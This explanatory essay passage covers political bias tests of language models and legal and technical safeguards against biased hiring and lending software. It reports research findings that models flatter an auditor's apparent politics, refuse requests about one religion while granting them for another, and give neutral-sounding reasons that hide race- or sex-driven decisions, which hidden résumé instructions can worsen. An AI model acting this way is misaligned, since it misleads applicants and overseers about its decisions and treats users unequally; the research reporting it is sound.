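OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades each answer separately. It asks five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It scores the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored as high as 0.107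 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

The two tests can give different results. A model that agreed enthusiastically with every user would treat liberals and conservatives alike, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down each time.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The low figure is less reassuring because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, almost one political response in 100 could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

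### What outside tests find

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for bias in how models frame their answers. They made 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to praise and criticise each. A grader then compared the answers for 38 techniques, including caveats that protect only one side. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered criticism of particular doctrines and movements instead. The researchers also ran Anthropic's test on several of the same models:

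| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Symmetry of framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% |

The framing scores may exaggerate the bias, because the subjects in a pair are not exactly equivalent. Obama and Reagan made different decisions, so accurate criticisms of them should differ. Such differences don't excuse refusing a request about one religion while granting the same request about another.

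In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models political questions and limited their answers to 30 words. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides otherwise, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right. Gemini's results show that balance was possible in 30 words, though the limit left little room for it. GPT-5.5 did well on mirrored requests, so a model that helps both sides equally may still take a side when asked a direct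 question.

The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections and forbade them to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, because the researchers had used its interface for developers. Companies would also normally want their models not to take sides, and the test removed that option. It is therefore better evidence of the models' default leanings than of what most voters read.

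A Swedish study used more ordinary tasks and found a milder result. The study, described in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), covered about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues in that year's Swedish election. Five of the six models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. This is compatible with the American findings, because the middle of Swedish politics may be on the left in the United States.

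A model's measured political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three standard questionnaires, but their answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be conservative. Such audits therefore partly measure a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

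The language of a request also affects how neutral a model's writing is. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88 per cent of the total variation came from differences between individual requests on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's position. When the researchers graded the opposing passages by Anthropic's method, 14.5 per cent of pairs were uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the most uneven topics, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models, so a user could not avoid it by switching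 to another company's model.

### The American order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor pays for removing the model. The order does not regulate sales to private customers.

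The White House budget office (OMB) then issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

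Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its standard clause after public comments. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon, by contrast, told its buyers in a memo of 20 October 2026 that compliance is mandatory and gave them sample contract language.

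Critics object that a government's definition of neutrality is itself partisan, and Trump's executive order on "woke" AI is good evidence for this. DEI is the only dogma it names, and all its examples of biased AI show a left-leaning bias. When he signed it, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. If a federal employee asked a model whether American employers treat Black applicants worse, a truthful answer would mention the experiments with fictitious résumés, which found that they did on average. An official could consider that answer ideological.

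Defenders can reply that any buyer may decide what to buy, and that the binding principles apply equally to a model that leans right. OMB's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to DEI. Google also admitted the error in one of the order's examples, in which an image generator changed the race of America's Founding Fathers.

These replies answer the objection to what the principles say better than the objection to who applies them. A vendor that doesn't know which answers might lose it a contract has a reason to favour whoever is in office. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that such pressure would fundamentally undermine trust in chatbots. Leo XIV's worry about a few people deciding AI's morality applies to officials as much as to companies. The danger would be smaller if agencies relied on published tests with mirrored requests,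 because these tests would also detect a model that favoured the government.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be completely neutral. The ideal of neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others. Moderation is also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Models learn from biased text and biased human ratings. Their answers also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation.

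The point about moderation especially undermines the idea that a developer could find the centre and train a model to stay there. Phan and colleagues come close to doing this by rewarding a small model for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. This raised its framing score from 21 to 62 per cent and its score on Anthropic's test from 82 to 98. They concede that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. The midpoint also moves whenever one side becomes more extreme.

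Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, but they recommend that developers approximate it. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". People can often tell which of two models is more neutral without knowing what a perfectly neutral one would do. For example, a model that writes campaign speeches for both parties is more neutral than one that writes them only for Democrats.

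Such comparisons become harder when the approximations conflict, and Fisher and colleagues describe eight of them. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the direct question, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased. Across all its conversations, it can treat every user alike, adapt to each user's leanings, or come with a public account of its biases. Adapting to each user, the opposite of treating everyone alike, gives people more control but may also confirm whatever they already believe. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and, as the vaccine example showed, a bad decision can mislead people about their health.

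The remaining way to approximate impartiality is to have models with different biases compete, as newspapers do. Grok and GPT came close to this in the midterm test, where one nearly always chose Republicans and the other Democrats. Together they were fairly balanced, but a voter who asked only one of them would have received answers that almost entirely favored one party. Variety helps only people who know how each model leans and consult more than one.

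## Safeguards and how well they work

A job applicant can't choose which software an employer uses to assess her, so she depends on safeguards that other people put in place. Developers can correct the software, auditors can test it, and employers can have staff check its advice. Legislators can require all of this and give her a right to an explanation and an appeal.

### Correcting the data

When a system predicts the wrong thing, training it on a better label helps. In the hospital software described earlier, a label that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. Better measures are hard to find because few organisations have anything as useful as a hospital's records of chronic conditions.

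Better samples help when the data contain too few examples of some groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then expanded its training data and revised the program. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the program's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of them. This suggests that bad publicity contributed as much to the improvement as better data, since Amazon could also have collected more photographs.

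Reweighting keeps the existing examples but changes how much each one counts. In a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed, an example from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,Y=y)}$$

Each example's weight is the share of examples with its group and outcome that there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. The biased managers in the earlier example hired 300 of 1,000 applicants from group X and 600 of 1,000 from group Y. At the overall rate of 45 per cent, they would have hired 450 from each. Each hired member of X therefore counts as 450/300 = 1.5 people, and each hired member of Y as 0.75. Each rejected member of X counts as 550/700 ≈ 0.79, and each rejected member of Y as 1.375. In the reweighted records, both groups have a success rate of 45 per cent, as do the north and south of the city, so a model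 trained on these records no longer learns to prefer southerners.

The company needs to know past applicants' groups to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use anyone's group. The method gives the right answer here because the two groups were equally well qualified. If the managers had had a good reason for part of the gap, reweighting would hide it. Reweighting also can't identify the members of X whom the managers wrongly rejected. It only gives more weight to those they hired, so if they hired people from X who reminded them of people from Y, the model will give higher scores to applicants with the same resemblance.

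### Fairness constraints and separate cut-offs

Developers can also change the learning program's objective. A fairness constraint adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the usual penalty for mistakes, to address the tendency of such programs to serve large groups better than small ones. In the earlier example, one rule made 85 mistakes, with error rates of 5 per cent for the majority and 40 per cent for the minority, while another made 100 mistakes, with an error rate of 10 per cent for each group. If the developer adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each percentage point of difference, the total penalty is $85+35\lambda$ for the first rule and 100 for the second. The program switches to the second rule once $\lambda$ exceeds 15/35, or about 0.43.

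Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and in this example the choice means misjudging 45 more members of the majority to misjudge 30 fewer members of the minority. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose that the people with a stake in a system negotiate such numbers. Their method covers accuracy and eight measures of fairness, and each party can state how much weight it gives each one. They report that few companies or public bodies use such corrections, partly because the measures conflict. Negotiation makes the choice visible, but a constraint still can't correct a wrong label. If the records understate what a group can do, the program will equalise errors that are measured against those records.

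The simplest correction leaves the model alone and changes the cut-off. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to choose a separate cut-off for each group so that error rates match. Suppose a company's test underrates group B because some questions assume experience that its members rarely have. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 could do the job:

| | Cut-off | Able applicants selected | Other applicants selected |
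|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Group B | 60 | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 40 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The lower cut-off gives able applicants in group B the same 80 per cent chance of passing as those in group A. It selects another 15 able people and another nine who can't do the job. But someone who scores 55 now passes only if she belongs to group B.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests, or to adjust the scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. EU law allows some measures in favour of disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995). The company would do better to find and replace the questions that underrate group B. This requires research and takes longer than changing a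 cut-off, but a score of 55 would then mean the same thing for everybody.

### Instructing and editing language models

Post-training addresses the associations that a language model has learned from its training text. It has probably reduced bias considerably, since leading models treated names about equally even in a disguised audit. It has also hidden some biases, such as the one against African American English, and may have reversed others. Only developers can post-train the leading commercial models. An employer that pays for access to such a model has other options, such as removing names from applications or telling the model not to discriminate.

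Karvonen and Marks tested both in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias by race and sex. Karvonen and Marks first reproduced this result by giving models real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the names, and asking whether to interview each candidate. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With these instructions, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models they tested.

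They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gaps grew, even though the instructions stayed the same. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. Every such gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction.

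The gaps were also hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but returned when they also told the models that the company would consider only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer could therefore test its instructions, find no bias, and later reintroduce it by adding a sentence about high standards.

Removing names did not work reliably either. When the researchers anonymised the résumés but added membership of a college's alumni network, the open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. Hiding names can also backfire with human recruiters. In a French experiment by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, employers who received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview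 minority candidates. The employers had volunteered, and many seem to have been giving minority candidates the benefit of the doubt, which they could not do once the résumés were anonymous.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the models. At each stage of its calculation, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the models invented texts about White and Black people and compared the average activations for the two. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction $u$ along which the model's representation of race varies. They also calculated the midpoint $b$ between the two averages along this direction. When the model later read a résumé, they replaced every activation $v$ with

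$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If texts about White people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2, then $b$ is 3, and the edit moves every applicant's position to 3. This removes the differences between applicants along this direction and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

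The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had found the direction using texts unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just judging its prestige. On a standard test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point and two others lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Where there was no bias to begin with, the edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

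Editing is the most promising of these methods for language models, but it requires access to a model's internals. An employer can edit an open-weight model it runs itself, but has to rely on the developer to edit GPT or Claude. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and they left out detailed job descriptions. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have smaller gaps between groups to correct. Editing also targets only the use of group membership, so a model that marks down people for gaps in their work history would still do so. An edited model might fail on questions where group differences matter, such as medical ones, so it makes sense to use the edit only for decisions like hiring.

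### The four-fifths rule

Audits can find bias from any source if the auditor measures the right thing. The most common measure in American hiring is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, which flags any group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's.

If an employer calls back 50 per cent of applicants with White names and 47.9 per cent of applicants with Black names, the ratio is 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Even rates of 50 and 40 per cent would just pass. Yet the 2.1-point gap is about the size that the largest field experiment found among big American companies. With 10,000 applicants in each group, Black applicants would get 210 fewer interviews, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

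The rule also raises false alarms. If an employer interviews five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but a difference of two people may well be due to chance. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds on both grounds and replaces them with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group. Auditors can also use these tests to find the smallest gap that the data could have revealed, so an employer with few minority applicants cannot present a lack of evidence as proof of fairness. The agencies that issued the 1978 guidelines knew the rule was rough and added that a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

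The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. A lender that accepts 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another has an acceptance ratio of 0.98, but it rejects people in the second group twice as often.

Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. A model might raise a group's scores because of one fact and lower them because of another, so that the two effects roughly cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara's thesis proposes using a second program to predict each person's group only from how much each fact contributed to their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. This test seems too strict to settle on its own whether a model is biased. The program that predicts skill at basketball from height would fail it, because the contribution of height reveals a lot about a player's sex. But an auditor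 could use a failure to decide where to look.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first American city to require audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates ratios like those in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

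Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer that uses AI only to rank applicants may decide that its recruiters still exercise judgement, and so it need not publish an audit. It also has a motive to decide this, because anyone suing it could use a bad ratio as evidence.

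In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had hardly tried to enforce the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two. The city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to report problems with hiring software. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

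The failure is stronger evidence against this law than against audits. A complaints system can't work when rejected applicants don't know that software assessed them, and the employers who failed to tell them are the ones the system most needs to reach. A city that wanted audits would have to make every employer above a certain size declare what software it uses. Even then, as the tests of language models showed, audit results for one set of instructions may not hold for the next.

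### People who review the software's advice

Human review is supposed to catch whatever errors remain, but the doctors using the hospital software hardly corrected its bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that people might follow a computer's recommendation because they think it is rational or infallible, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this directly in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The candidates' names and the associations they belonged to indicated whether they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated so that they could control how strongly it favoured one race.

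People chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they worked without AI or when its recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test language models before HR departments take their advice. In certain conditions, the bias influenced even participants who said that the recommendations were poor or unimportant to them. It helped a little if people first took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status. They were then 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

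The participants were not professional recruiters and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Professionals might be more careful or more rushed. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer who has every résumé, full authority to disagree and no bias when working without AI can still pass on the software's bias. A company that says it keeps "a human in the loop" has therefore not shown that the human corrects anything. Roy and colleagues also cite earlier research that found human involvement is not always a safeguard.

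Recruiters would probably do better if they judged each application before seeing the software's score, but this would take up most of the time the software saves. At five minutes each, reading 1,000 applications takes about 83 hours. Recruiters could instead judge a random 100 without the scores, which takes about eight hours, and then compare their choices with the software's. This doesn't protect every applicant, but it would reveal whether the software strongly favors one group. Recruiters who always see the scores would be likely to adopt that preference without noticing.

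### Explanation, appeal and participation

All the safeguards discussed so far aim at better or more equal decisions, but that isn't enough to protect dignity. Equal error rates would not have helped the woman whom the Robodebt scheme falsely accused of hiding income. With an explanation, she would have learned that the government had averaged her annual income, and in a proper appeal an official would have had to look at her payslips. Explanation and appeal protect dignity even when outcomes are already equal, because they give people the standing to question what others have decided about them, which Martini and Nink insist on.

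An explanation can do this only if it is true, and language models give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning, and gave a neutral-sounding reason every time. Roy and colleagues found that the reasons models gave often did not match their decisions, and that hidden instructions in a résumé could make the mismatch worse. A company that passed such reasons on to a rejected applicant would deceive her, perhaps unknowingly.

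A more reliable method is to change one fact and run the software again. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations explain decisions this way, for example by telling a borrower that the bank would have accepted her with $3,000 more in savings. This doesn't depend on an explanation generated by the model. But it can be selective, since any of several changes would usually have altered the result, and a bank could mention savings and leave out the postcode.

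To appeal effectively, people must also be able to find out the grounds of a decision and what may be wrong with them. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, makes this point in a comment on Colorado's new rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, and wants reviewers to record what they actually considered. But appeals are a weak protection against bias. Each applicant sees only her own rejection, so a pattern that affects thousands of women may look to each of them like bad luck. Appeals also take time, which those with the most at stake may not have.

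Participation means that the people a system affects help design it, particularly by helping to choose its goals and measures, where a developer may not notice that anything is at stake. In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this with a charity that collects and distributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their priorities, and the models voted on each delivery. Participants felt that the models represented them, and the distribution of food improved. Participation protects dignity to some extent because it gives people a say in the rules applied to them. It suits a charity with a stable community better than a bank with a million future applicants, because the bank can't consult most of them. The bank may also use the involvement of a few representatives as an excuse to ignore everyone else.

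Finally, documentation protects people only if someone uses it. If a developer records what data it used, what purposes it tested the system for and where the system failed, an employer can avoid using the system for a task it is unsuited to, and an auditor or court can later find out who knew what. Keeping these records is dull and costs fairly little. Without them, most of the other safeguards depend on the developer's memory and goodwill.

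### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring, university admissions, public benefits and some kinds of policing. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. This second requirement is important because representative, accurate data can still reflect past racism, as the university's admissions records did.

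Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under the same article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This seems optimistic given the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

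Checking for bias often requires data that European privacy law restricts, such as people's religion or disabilities. The Act therefore contains an exception, now in Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*. The European Commission's proposal, published on IPEX, a site for European parliaments, had aimed to help providers and users of all AI systems use sensitive data in this way. The EU's data protection authorities replied that such use should still be allowed only where strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

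Because of this caution, a provider that is unsure whether its check is "strictly necessary" may decide not to run it. But a database of applicants' religions and illnesses, collected to prevent discrimination, would also be very useful to someone who wanted to discriminate. Sex and age are not specially protected data, so companies can test for bias based on either under the ordinary privacy rules.

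None of the rules for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), systems in areas such as hiring and credit must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) says in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties on data and human oversight have not changed.

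One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. People who want stricter rules also have reason to be disappointed, because applicants will go without these protections for another 16 months.

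### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. In May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

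Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care and public services, with exceptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what part the software played. They can then ask the company to correct false data and have a person reconsider the decision.

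The law's definition of "meaningful human review" is better than most. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the underlying evidence, and "not default to the system output". Wilson and colleagues' participants did default to it, and a rule can't by itself stop reviewers from doing the same. A company has to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with thousands of rejected applicants could argue that it can't afford the reviews.

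Most of the new law protects people's right to question a decision, and so their dignity, more than it protects groups from unequal outcomes. It does not require anyone to test for bias. People can correct facts about themselves but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If a model underrates an applicant because of her postcode, she has nothing to correct, because the postcode is accurate. She would have to persuade the human reviewer or sue under the state's existing law against discrimination.

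If she sues, the new law helps her by letting a court hold both the developer and the company that used the software liable, each according to its share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. This division of responsibility is close to the one suggested earlier. Complying with the rules on notice and review is no defence to a claim of discrimination.

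California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they go further in one way, because companies must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But the rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a person with the power to decide understands the software's output and analyses it along with other relevant information. If Wilson and colleagues are right, this exemption may cover systems whose bias affects applicants by influencing the person who reviews the output.

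In late October 2026, Colorado's attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply after the rules were published. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also objected that the attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining that phrase. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

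The promise should worry applicants too, because the biases that systems learn from data are rarely intentional. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties of notice, explanation and review, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before it faces a lawsuit. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.
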